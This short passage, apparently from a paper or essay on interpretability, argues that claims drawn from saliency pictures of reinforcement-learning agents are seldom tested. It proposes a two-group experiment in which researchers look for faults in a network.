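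The defence also assumes that the tests take place, but they did for only three of the 46 claims in Atrey's survey. A direct test of the defence would be to give two groups of researchers the same faulty network, show the pictures to only one group, and count the faults each group finds and confirms. The study in which students watched Breakout is the closest to this, but the students only had to choose between two programs, not come up with an explanation and test it.
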